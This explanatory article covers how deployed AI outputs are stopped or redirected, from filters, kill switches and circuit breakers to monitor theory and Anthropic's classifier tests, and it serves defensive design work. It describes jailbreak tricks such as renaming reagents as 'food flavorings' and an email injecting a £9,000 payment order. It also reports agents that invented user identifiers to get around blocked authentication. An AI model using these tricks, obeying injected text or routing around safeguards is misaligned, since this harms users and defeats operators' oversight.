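# Kill switches and routing layers for deployed AI systems: how model outputs are stopped or redirected, and what that guarantees

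## What can be stopped or redirected, and at what point

People usually reach a commercial AI model through software run by an operator, the company that offers the chatbot or coding assistant. This software passes each request to the model, inspects the output and delivers it to the user. The operator can therefore refuse a request before the model processes it, stop an answer partway through, send the request to a different model, hand the conversation to an employee, or take the whole service offline.

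Public discussion often confuses policy filters with kill switches. A policy filter checks the content of each request or output and allows, blocks or changes it while the service keeps running. A kill switch stops a system, or a defined part of it, regardless of the content of any single output, and keeps it stopped until someone restores it. A kill switch doesn't depend on judging content accurately, as a filter does, but it stops harmless answers along with harmful ones.

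Kill switches are much older than AI. Factory machines have red emergency-stop buttons, and machine-safety standards sort such stops into categories. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where "safety instrumented systems" halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions. Software engineers use feature flags, settings that turn a piece of code on or off while the program runs, without a new release. Unleash, which sells feature-flag software and so has an interest in promoting it, cites two 2025 outages as consequences of not using flags. Google Cloud went down globally after a routine change that no flag protected, and Cloudflare had a five-hour outage after a configuration update. Neither outage involved AI. In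 *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, *Scientific American*, September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI describes the factory version as one big switch, but the AI version as "more of an aspiration than a reality".

### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about doses and can renew prescriptions. A customer's question first reaches a gateway, the program through which all traffic enters. The gateway checks who is asking and enforces usage limits, so the operator can block one account or all of them here. The question then goes through an input check, usually a classifier, which is a model that sorts requests or outputs into allowed and not allowed. The classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards. A router then decides which model, queue or person handles the request. The chosen model produces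 its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and an output check inspects the text before or while the customer reads it.

If the assistant can renew prescriptions, it is an agent, meaning a model run by a program that carries out its outputs as actions through tools, accounts and other software. Part of the model's output is then a tool call, such as an instruction to the prescription database. The program returns the tool's result to the model, which may make many more calls before the customer sees a reply. Each call adds two places to intervene, just before the tool runs and just after.

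Products cover only some of these points. Microsoft's platform for deploying models, Foundry, supports checks at four: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and apply only to agents. An operator chooses a risk to look for, where to check for it, and how to respond. Models can either annotate the text or annotate and block it, while agents can only block it. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model, but assigning the agent a guardrail completely replaces the model's, so a team that has tuned the model's filter can lose all of its settings.

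The Agent Control Specification, an open standard for placing checks around agents, makes a finer division. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026) announced it on 2 June and listed five checkpoints, but Microsoft's fuller description lists eight: at the start of the agent's run, on the user's input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, on the final output, and at shutdown. No single component covers all eight. agentgateway (2026), a gateway product that works with the specification, covers the four around model and tool calls at the network layer, so the checks at startup, input, output and shutdown need other code.

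A check's options depend on where it sits along the path. In Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, a developer's check can deny a tool call or require confirmation before the tool runs. Afterward, the check can only let the result through or alter it, because the action, such as renewing a prescription or sending an email, has already happened.

A check's position also determines how much information it has. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that must not email anyone outside the company. A rule placed just before the tool call can read the recipient's address and block the call if the address is external, but a classifier that reads only the text of the email cannot see the address. Microsoft makes the same point about permissions. A credential that is fine for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document, but traditional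 access control checks only whether the credential is valid.

### Six interventions compared

The result of filtering depends on whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer. Microsoft's filter for OpenAI's models returns an error (code 400) if the prompt falls into a blocked category. If the prompt passes but the answer is blocked, the call still registers as successful, but the text is missing and a field in the response gives the content filter as the reason the answer ended. The pharmacy's programmers have to turn either signal into a message customers can understand.

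A mid-answer halt is a filter that acts on an answer while the model is still generating it. Most chat products show text as it is generated, so the operator must choose whether to check the text before or after showing it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both options. By default, the service holds back a chunk of text, checks it, and releases it only if it passes. In asynchronous mode, the service shows each token immediately and runs the check in the background, and Microsoft guarantees the stop signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. In a sample response in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the opening words appear before the check for copyrighted text ends the stream. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the pharmacy. It recommends asynchronous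 mode for uses such as internal development tools, and only where the application can remove text that a user has already seen.

In a reroute, the router sends the request to a fallback, which takes over when the normal path is blocked or broken. The fallback can be another model, an older version, a fixed message or a manual process. Human escalation passes a conversation or a pending action to a person who can decide or intervene. In the Agent Control Specification, "escalate" is one of four verdicts, along with allow, warn and deny.

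A circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, is an automatic switch that cuts off a component when a measurement crosses a threshold and later tests whether the component can be restored. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, describes three states. In the closed state, as in a closed electrical circuit, requests flow, and the breaker counts recent failures. If failures exceed a set number within a set period, the breaker opens and starts a timer. While it is open, every request fails immediately or receives a default or stored answer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a limited number of requests through. A run of successes closes it, and a single failure reopens it and restarts the timer.

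A kill switch for an agent typically takes away what the agent needs to act. TechTarget, a trade publication for corporate IT staff, lists revoking the agent's credentials, cutting its network connections and terminating the programs that run it. It also advises operators to keep the switch outside the model's reasoning loop, in separate software that the agent cannot alter. One practical reason to do this is that a stop instruction written into the prompt sits in the same stream of text as the user's messages, retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's words. Microsoft regards such instructions as useful but unenforceable. TechTarget gives a different reason, that an agent with the option to ignore a stop command will ignore it, but offers no evidence for this sweeping claim.

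The table compares the six. The "trigger" is the signal, threshold or human decision that causes a stop, reroute or escalation.

| Intervention | Unit of decision | Depends on content? | Trigger | Does it stay on? | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy filter | One request or output | Yes | Classifier or written rule | No, the next request starts afresh | An error, a refusal or an altered answer |
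| Mid-answer halt | One answer in progress | Yes | Classifier running on the partial text | No | The beginning of an answer, then a stop |
| Reroute | One request, or all traffic to one model | Sometimes; an outage can also cause it | Classifier, fault signal or operator | For that request, or until the operator changes it back | An answer from another source, or a fixed message |
| Human escalation | One conversation or pending action | Usually | Classifier, rule, or the user's own request | Until the person decides | A wait, then a person's reply or decision |
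| Circuit breaker | A component | Not on any single output, though it may count flagged ones | A measured rate passing a threshold | Until a trial succeeds | An immediate error, a stored answer or a fallback |
| Kill switch | A system or a defined part of it | No | A person, or an alarm wired to the switch | Until someone restores the system | An outage notice, a fallback or nothing |

The rows overlap in some cases. Rerouting all traffic away from a model is a kill switch for that model, and so is a circuit breaker that an administrator forces open and leaves open.

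### One dangerous request and one faulty update

A customer asks the pharmacy's AI assistant how to poison a relative without a doctor noticing. The input classifier rates the request as high-severity violence, the service returns an error, and the customer sees a refusal. Other customers are unaffected. If the customer disguises the question as a scene from a novel and it passes the input check, the output check can still block the answer, because it judges the answer itself and does not depend on how the question was framed. A filter is the right tool here because the harm is confined to one exchange, the content reveals it, and nothing needs to be restored afterwards. Shutting down the assistant would deprive thousands of customers of a working service because of one person.

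Suppose an overnight update shifts a decimal point in the dose table that the assistant consults, so that every dose it gives is ten times too high. The answers are polite, fluent and on topic. A filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm correctly passes them all, because they contain none of these. Microsoft also offers a "groundedness" check, which compares an answer with the source documents behind it, but this would not catch the error either, because the answers match the faulty table.

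A better filter, such as a rule that blocks any dose above the legal maximum, would have worked. But somebody would have had to anticipate this failure, and the next faulty update will break something else. A kill switch requires less foresight, because someone who knows that the service is doing harm can stop it before anyone understands why.

It does still require that someone know. The relevant quantity is the time to stop: the time from the first harmful output to the last, made up of detection, decision, propagation (the stop command reaching every running copy) and the finishing of work already under way. As an illustration with invented figures, let the assistant give 200 answers a minute. If staff need 30 minutes to connect the first complaints, 10 minutes to agree on a shutdown and one minute to carry it out, and if answers in progress add next to nothing, the count of wrong answers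 is

200 × (30 + 10 + 1) = 8,200.

TechTarget says a kill switch should take effect in fractions of a second. This may be decisive for an agent that issues commands at machine speed. In the pharmacy, it would prevent about 200 of the 8,200 wrong answers, whereas halving the detection time would prevent 3,000.

### A breaker that counts filter hits

An operator can combine the two approaches by using the filter to check each output and a circuit breaker to track how often the filter flags one. If the output filter normally flags 0.5 per cent of the pharmacy's answers, it will flag about five in a five-minute window of 1,000 answers. If the flags were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be √(1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 2.2, so a breaker set to open at 50 flags would almost never open by chance. Fifty flags mean that something has changed, perhaps a new trick for getting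 around the model's training or a bad model version, and the breaker cuts the model off without waiting for anyone to read the flagged answers.

The independence assumption is the weak spot, because one determined person can produce fifty flagged answers alone and so switch the service off for everyone. To guard against this, the operator can count distinct accounts or give each account its own breaker. Microsoft already uses a slower version of the second option for its Azure OpenAI service. When it confirms that a customer's abuse has passed a threshold, it emails the customer, usually allows an explanation or a remedy, and may suspend access if the abuse continues or is severe. Content triggers the process, but a suspension applies to the whole account, whatever its next request contains.

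When a single breaker covers several independent resources, failures in one can block access to the rest. This is a reason for the pharmacy to put a separate breaker on each model version. Microsoft also notes that one failure can provide enough information to justify opening a breaker immediately, without waiting for a set number of failures. An operator could reserve this for the most serious category of output.

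The circuit breaker design fits AI least well when service is being restored. Engineers devised it for overloaded servers and broken connections, where a pause gives the fault time to clear or staff time to repair it. A pause alone does not fix a defective model. If the breaker goes half-open on a timer, the trial requests come from real customers, who receive whatever the defective model produces. The guide's alternative is to replace the timer with a special health-check operation. For a model, that could be a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which harm nobody if the model fails them. An operator may reasonably go further and require a person to approve the restart, as with a kill switch.

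None of this helps with the misplaced decimal point, because the filter doesn't flag it and the rate of filter hits stays at 0.5 per cent. To catch the error, a breaker would have to track something else, such as complaints, corrections by pharmacists, or sudden jumps in the average dose.

### When the check breaks, and when stopping does harm

When a check fails, a fail-open system lets traffic through and a fail-closed system blocks it. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and returns the normal success code, with an error message in one field of the response. A programmer who doesn't check that field will unknowingly pass unfiltered text to users. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, by contrast, prescribes fail-closed handling when a policy, the evidence for it or the processing of a verdict fails.

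Under a fail-closed design, every filter outage becomes a service outage, so an attacker who can overload the filter can take the service down. Under a fail-open design, the same attacker gets access to the model without the filter. Failing open is probably tolerable for a tool that suggests recipe ideas, but it is hard to defend for an agent with access to a prescription database. When a fail-open filter feeds the breaker described above, a filter outage reduces the number of hits to zero, so the breaker does not trip. The breaker should therefore count filter errors as failures too.

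The same choice applies to kill switches, since the stop command usually travels over a network that may itself be down. TechTarget suggests that an agent should enter a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controller. Nitzberg proposed to Hall a stricter form, in which each data-center chip runs only if it receives a regular keep-alive message: "Every minute, some message must come in." Cutting the connection would then stop the system, whereas with an ordinary switch it would block the stop command. The drawback is that any signalling fault also halts healthy machines.

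Even a stop that works perfectly can make things worse. If the pharmacy's agent loses its credentials after cancelling an old prescription but before issuing the new one, the patient is left with neither. An outage notice is a bad reply to someone who has just typed that they have swallowed too many tablets. Engineers therefore use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm, which is not always the same as being off. For the agent, reaching a safe state might mean undoing the cancellation before it stops. TechTarget recommends such rollbacks when a stop interrupts a transaction. It also describes a gentler measure, session quarantine, which suspends one problematic thread of work while everything else continues. For the customer in danger, the safe state is a fixed message with an emergency number, or connection to a pharmacist.

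### Many levels, many owners

In practice, control lies with several organisations, not just the operator. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish levels of intervention that run from chips and data centers up to the software and communications through which a model acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", the party technically able to carry out a shutdown, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The available actions at each level range from narrow to broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut connections among many, and a data center can disconnect a single chip or everything in the building.

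The pharmacy can close its assistant. The company that supplies the model can revoke the pharmacy's access or withdraw the model from all its customers, and the cloud provider can cut the power. Which of them should act depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues write that blocking an address or revoking an account may be enough to stop a malicious user of a commercial model. If an agent has escaped its container without the knowledge of the company running it, several owners may have to coordinate broader measures. Someone then has to establish where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and that a global one is almost impossible.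 Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers the term "an ecosystem of actions", which fairly describes what CSET maps. It is also a reason to doubt that legislators who propose a mandatory kill switch all mean the same thing.

A stop aimed at one group of users can cut off everyone if the operator cannot identify that group. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The order applied whether or not any output was harmful, so it was a kill switch rather than a filter. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut down both models worldwide, including for Americans.

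## What stopping, editing and switching can enforce in theory

Anthropic's difficulty was specific to one order, but other limits apply to every monitor that can only watch a system and halt it. Computer scientists proved these limits long before there were language models.

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that observe a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". It cannot enforce liveness properties, which are rules of the form "this eventually happens". "Safety" here is a technical term that has little to do with danger, so a rule that an agent never sends email on Tuesdays counts as a safety property.

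### Why halting can only enforce "never"

A run is the sequence of steps a program takes. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at a definite step, and every run with the same steps up to and including that one also breaks it, whatever happens afterwards. "The assistant never emails a patient's record outside the company" is a safety property, since no later action can unsend the email. For a liveness property, every unfinished run can be continued in at least one way that satisfies it. "Every customer who reports an overdose eventually reaches a pharmacist" is a liveness property, because a pharmacist may still pick up however long the customer has waited.

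Schneider's argument rests on three limits of the monitor. First, it observes a single run, so it cannot enforce a rule about how different runs compare. Second, it has no access to later steps. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor has to halt the program, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might stop before taking them. Third, a monitor that rejects a run has to do so after finitely many steps. Any rule that fits these constraints is a safety property.

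Under the overdose rule, no step justifies a halt, and halting would guarantee that the customer reaches nobody. The operator could add a deadline and require that the customer reach a pharmacist within 60 seconds. The rule would then be a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline has broken it for good. Halting still would not help, since time keeps passing after the assistant stops. Schneider uses a deadline of this kind to show that a halting monitor cannot enforce every safety property. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the limit, because a halted program takes no more steps, but halting would still leave the customer without a pharmacist.

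Several monitors in a row enforce all their rules jointly, so operators can write one small monitor for each rule. A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids every action enforces every safety property that an idle program satisfies. A kill switch thrown before the service opens does this, but it also prevents the service from doing anything useful.

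### A two-state monitor for payments

Suppose the pharmacy chain also runs an agent that reads supplier email and pays invoices. Attackers can hide instructions in an email, so the operator adopts the rule "no payment after reading an untrusted message". Schneider gives a similar example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file. He writes such rules as security automata, machines with a set of states (two for the payment rule) and, for each state, a list of permitted actions. If the current state doesn't permit the program's next action, the monitor halts the program before the action takes effect.

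| Current state | Agent makes a payment | Agent reads an untrusted message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | Allow, stay clean | Allow, move to exposed | Allow, stay clean |
| Exposed | Halt | Allow, stay exposed | Allow, stay exposed |

On Monday morning the agent starts clean and pays a £400 invoice from the approved list, which leaves the monitor's state unchanged. It then opens an email from an unknown sender, and the monitor moves to the exposed state. The email includes a line telling AI assistants to pay £9,000 into a new account. The agent drafts a reply, which the exposed state permits, but when it calls the payment tool, the monitor halts it before the money is sent. The monitor needs only to track whether the agent has read an email, without judging what the email says.

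On Tuesday the agent opens no email and never pays the insulin supplier, who stops delivering. The automaton permits the whole run. Adding states would not help, because at every point the agent could still make the payment next. In Schneider's parallel example from online commerce, an automaton can forbid a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can always do nothing.

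The rule is also cruder than the operator's requirement that no outside message influence a payment. Whether an email influenced a payment depends on what the agent would have paid in a different run, without that email, so no monitor of this kind can enforce the exact requirement. It can enforce a stricter rule that implies the requirement, but that rule also blocks every legitimate payment that falls due after the first outside email. Restarting the agent with an empty memory would justify a return to the clean state only if nothing from the message survives in its notes, files or drafts.

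### What editing adds

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, call Schneider's type of monitor a truncation automaton because it can only cut a run short. They define stronger types as well. A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. A kill switch corresponds roughly to a truncation automaton, though people often use it for reasons that no automaton encodes. Either way, halting a system cannot make it take an action. A policy filter that replaces an answer with a refusal suppresses one output and inserts another, and a router that diverts a request suppresses a call to one model and inserts a call to a different one.

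To compare these monitors, Ligatti and colleagues require them to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. Without transparency, enforcement is trivial, because a monitor that outputs nothing is sound for any rule.

Whether editing can enforce more than truncation depends on when the monitor must release actions. If it must release each permitted action before considering the next, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, an edit automaton enforces exactly the same rules as a truncation automaton. To enforce a rule that is not a safety property, it would have to alter a run that breaks the rule now but might satisfy it later. It could then no longer let the run through unchanged if later actions made it valid.

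Edit automata can enforce more than safety properties because they can hold actions back. The pharmacy agent, for example, loses its credentials between cancelling an old prescription and issuing the new one. "Every cancellation is followed by a replacement" is not a safety property, because a run violates it after the cancellation and satisfies it again after the replacement. An edit automaton can hold the cancellation until the replacement arrives, then send both to the database together. If no replacement comes, it sends neither. Ligatti and colleagues showed that, for runs that end, this technique enforces any property a computer can check.

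*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the theory to programs that may run forever. Edit automata can then enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back all the program's actions until the audit occurs, but this does not guarantee an audit. If the program never performs one, the monitor releases nothing, and the rule is satisfied because nothing has happened.

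A monitor still cannot enforce the rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed when there are two or more resources. A program can close each one in turn while always keeping another open, so the monitor may never reach a point where it can safely release what it has held back. Similarly, a helpline can eventually answer every caller and still always have someone waiting.

Holding back also works only for actions that can wait. An agent that queries a database needs the answer before it can choose its next step, and Ligatti and colleagues name interactive programs like this as the usual case in which a monitor must handle each action as it happens. Email is harder still, because a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, see how the agent handles the reply, and then decide not to send it. So editing in the strong sense may be possible for an agent's changes to the pharmacy's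 own records, but not for most of its dealings with the outside world.

Text is easier to hold back. Microsoft's default streaming mode, which checks each chunk before release, works as an edit automaton, but its asynchronous mode does not, because it releases text before the check finishes. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies the theory to checks made before release. For a policy that consists of an ordered pair of text patterns, it establishes that checking each chunk this way gives the same result as searching all the text so far, though this guarantee covers only a rule about strings.

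Unlike truncation, suppression leaves the agent running, so it can try something else. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes this on τ-Bench, which tests agents on simulated customer-service requests. When safety checks blocked a direct violation, models found other unsafe routes and invented user identifiers to get past authentication. Halting at the first attempt would have ended those runs, along with any useful work left in them.

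### Switching to a trusted backup

Routing to a fallback has its own theory, from control engineering. In a 2001 article, Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described the Simplex architecture. It has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. In a doctoral thesis, Crenshaw (2008) describes the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

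*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified sorting program works on a list through a verified component that lets it rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. When it finishes, a quick test checks whether the list is in order. If the test fails or a timer runs out, a slow but verified program sorts the list. Errors in the fast program can therefore delay the result but not make it incorrect.

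An aircraft cannot discard a wrong command so easily, and often nobody knows what the correct command would have been. Simplex therefore checks only whether a command might take the aircraft outside the region in which the simple controller can stabilise it. The switch rejects any command that might do so and lets all others through, right or wrong. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that an older set of control laws, developed for the 747, can handle.

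The guarantee therefore depends on when the switch happens. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate the states that a rule allows from the states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but no brakes can save it. With maximum braking a, a car at distance d from the wall can stop only if its speed v satisfies

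v² ≤ 2ad.

If a is 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles an hour needs about 125 metres to stop, and a car two feet from the wall can stop in time only if it is going no faster than about 7 miles an hour. In general, let R be the set of states from which the backup, if it took over, would keep the system within the allowed states from then on. The switch may let an action through only if the resulting state is still in R.

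This condition does not depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. This is the design's main attraction for an operator whose model supplier releases new versions every few months.

Switching to a backup can also come too late when an agent is changing a database. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 patients' allergy records from an old table to a new one. For each patient, it writes the new row and then deletes the old one, so each patient's allergies are always on file somewhere. After 4,000 patients, a monitor detects a fault and switches to the backup, an older program that reads only the old table. The backup finds no allergies for those 4,000 patients and would let a penicillin prescription through. Every state along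 the way was allowed, but this backup could not have recovered from any state after the first deletion. If the agent instead copies all 10,000 rows and deletes nothing until someone has checked the copy, the backup can take over at any point during the copying. A database transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a unit, gives the same protection until it commits.

R also depends on the backup being as dependable as the proof assumes. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, reports Sha's finding that reliability comes from a simple, dependable core and that diversity alone can improve or reduce it. A read-only mode, a fixed message or a paper form is much closer to such a core than a second large language model, which adds diversity.

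Switching too early is also a problem. The F-16 fighter's Auto GCAS system takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved an unconscious student pilot whose aircraft had dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. To decide when the system should act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded from these tests that a takeover would not annoy pilots if less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Few operators of AI systems could give the equivalent threshold for their own fallback.

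### What the proofs assume, and what free text does to them

These results rest on a short list of assumptions.

1. The monitor observes every relevant action before it takes effect. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the rule must cover them all. For the payment rule these would include buying gift cards, changing a standing order, and emailing a colleague to ask for a transfer.
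2. The monitor can recognise a violation, which means that some computation returns a definite yes or no for every action.
3. The program cannot alter the monitor. The monitor's rules and its record of the current state must sit where the program cannot write to them, and Sha demands the same protection for the backup.
4. The monitor acts in time and has enough control over the program to stop it.

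The pharmacy can come close to meeting all of these for its payment agent if every payment goes through a single tool and a list of approved senders determines which messages count as untrusted.

For free text, the second assumption fails because "harmful" has no exact definition that a program can compute. A classifier returns a yes or no for every text, so an edit automaton built on one provably releases nothing that the classifier flags. But the proof does not guarantee that the flags match harm, and people can only measure how well they do. Having a language model check the rule does not provide that guarantee either, since *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes such verification as easy to scale but lacking formal soundness.

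Some of the other assumptions hold better than others. The output check can read every word before release, but the harm may come from combining innocent-looking answers that someone collected through several accounts. The survey finds a related gap in existing monitors for agents, whose guarantees cover only the next step or a few steps. Anyone who influences the text the classifier reads can influence its verdict without tampering with its code. Timing is the smallest problem, as long as users will tolerate a delay.

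Soundness thus becomes a rate of misses, and transparency a rate of false alarms. For example, if a filter misses 1 per cent of harmful answers and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful answers gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The real risk is higher, because a person who finds a wording that gets past the filter can use it again.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends the theory of enforcement to agents that use tools and includes the error rate in the mathematics. One of its results uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, to find the test with the fewest false alarms at a miss rate the operator has agreed in advance to tolerate. This test flags a case when the evidence is sufficiently more probable under a violation than under harmless behaviour. The paper also examines when richer observations improve the trade-off.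 The rule against emailing outsiders is an extreme case, because the recipient's address shows whether an email breaks it.

The mathematics does not determine which miss rate to tolerate. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with Auto GCAS on fighter jets. Lift doors that fail to detect a person can injure them, while a false alarm is a minor nuisance to passengers, who can nearly always take the stairs. The engineers of Auto GCAS kept false alarms very low because one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

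## Detecting a harmful output and cutting it off

An operator has to know what its filter misses before it can decide which miss rate to tolerate. The misses that testing finds depend on how engineers built the filter, what the filter reads and which attacks they tried on it. The best-documented filters are a family of classifiers that Anthropic built mainly to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation.

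### From written rules to a classifier

The engineers begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that define allowed and forbidden categories. The chemical-weapons version allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, but forbids purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Without the allowed categories, the classifier refuses too many harmless requests.

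A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. These examples are translated, paraphrased and inserted into known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model also invents new jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones. The engineers add harmless text from contractors and train a language model to classify all of this text as harmful or harmless. To cover a new threat, they edit the rules and repeat the process.

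The first generation had an input classifier, which read the prompt, and an output classifier, which estimated after every token the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer once this estimate crossed a threshold.

Checking the prompt and the answer separately left the model open to some attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Others split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

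Filters in current products read more than the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including its memory, connected services, web search results and files. This makes it harder to get a harmful request past the checks by putting it in a document, but a file can also trigger a block when the customer has typed nothing suspicious. At the pharmacy, a supplier's toxicology sheet might trigger a block by accident, or an attacker could write a web page to trigger one deliberately.

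A classifier also has to be switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an 11-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. Accuracy figures for a classifier leave out such gaps. If a filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests it checks, but a tenth of all harmful requests never pass through it, the operator catches 85.5 per cent of the total.

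### Choosing a threshold

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a classifier's score into a decision. Suppose the pharmacy tests its filter on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations. With the threshold at 0.5, it might catch 90 of the harmful ones and flag 20 harmless ones. At 0.2, it might catch 97 and flag 150. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer harmful conversations but flagging more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier can reduce both errors.

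Sharma and colleagues first capped false positives. They allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and set looser limits of 5 per cent on two other tests. They then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. *What Can Be Enforced?* instead fixes the tolerable miss rate and then minimises false positives. The choice matters commercially because the rate an operator fixes in advance is the one it can promise to customers.

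Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. It set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5, a model released in 2026 with strong biology and hacking abilities, than for earlier models. The wider margin blocks more legitimate questions close to the boundary.

### What the tests measured

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. Through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, they invited 405 people to look for a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one method that works on most questions in a field. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, could earn up to $15,000 for a report, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model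 gives. However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

A later version used smaller models and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95 per cent of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model's own training alone. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a net increase of 19. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. People usually quote these figures, but they describe a different system from the one that withstood the human attackers.

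Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the later work, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug-bounty program, while the 2025 paper reports none. The two accounts may cover different rounds of testing.

The successor uses a linear probe to avoid most of its computation. As a model generates text, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score, so it needs no second model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

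In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

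| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Compute, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
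| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in compute is large. Anthropic puts the total added cost at about 1 per cent when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 per cent, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic also reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the 0.38 per cent comes from an older system with different rules and thresholds. The 0.05 per cent comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking any. It includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones, so false positives made up at most 0.05 per cent of traffic.

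The evidence for improved robustness is that 198,000 attempts turned up only one vulnerability in the new system. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average. If discoveries were independent, the same rate would still have produced one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The new system is probably more robust, but we can't tell from this test by how much.

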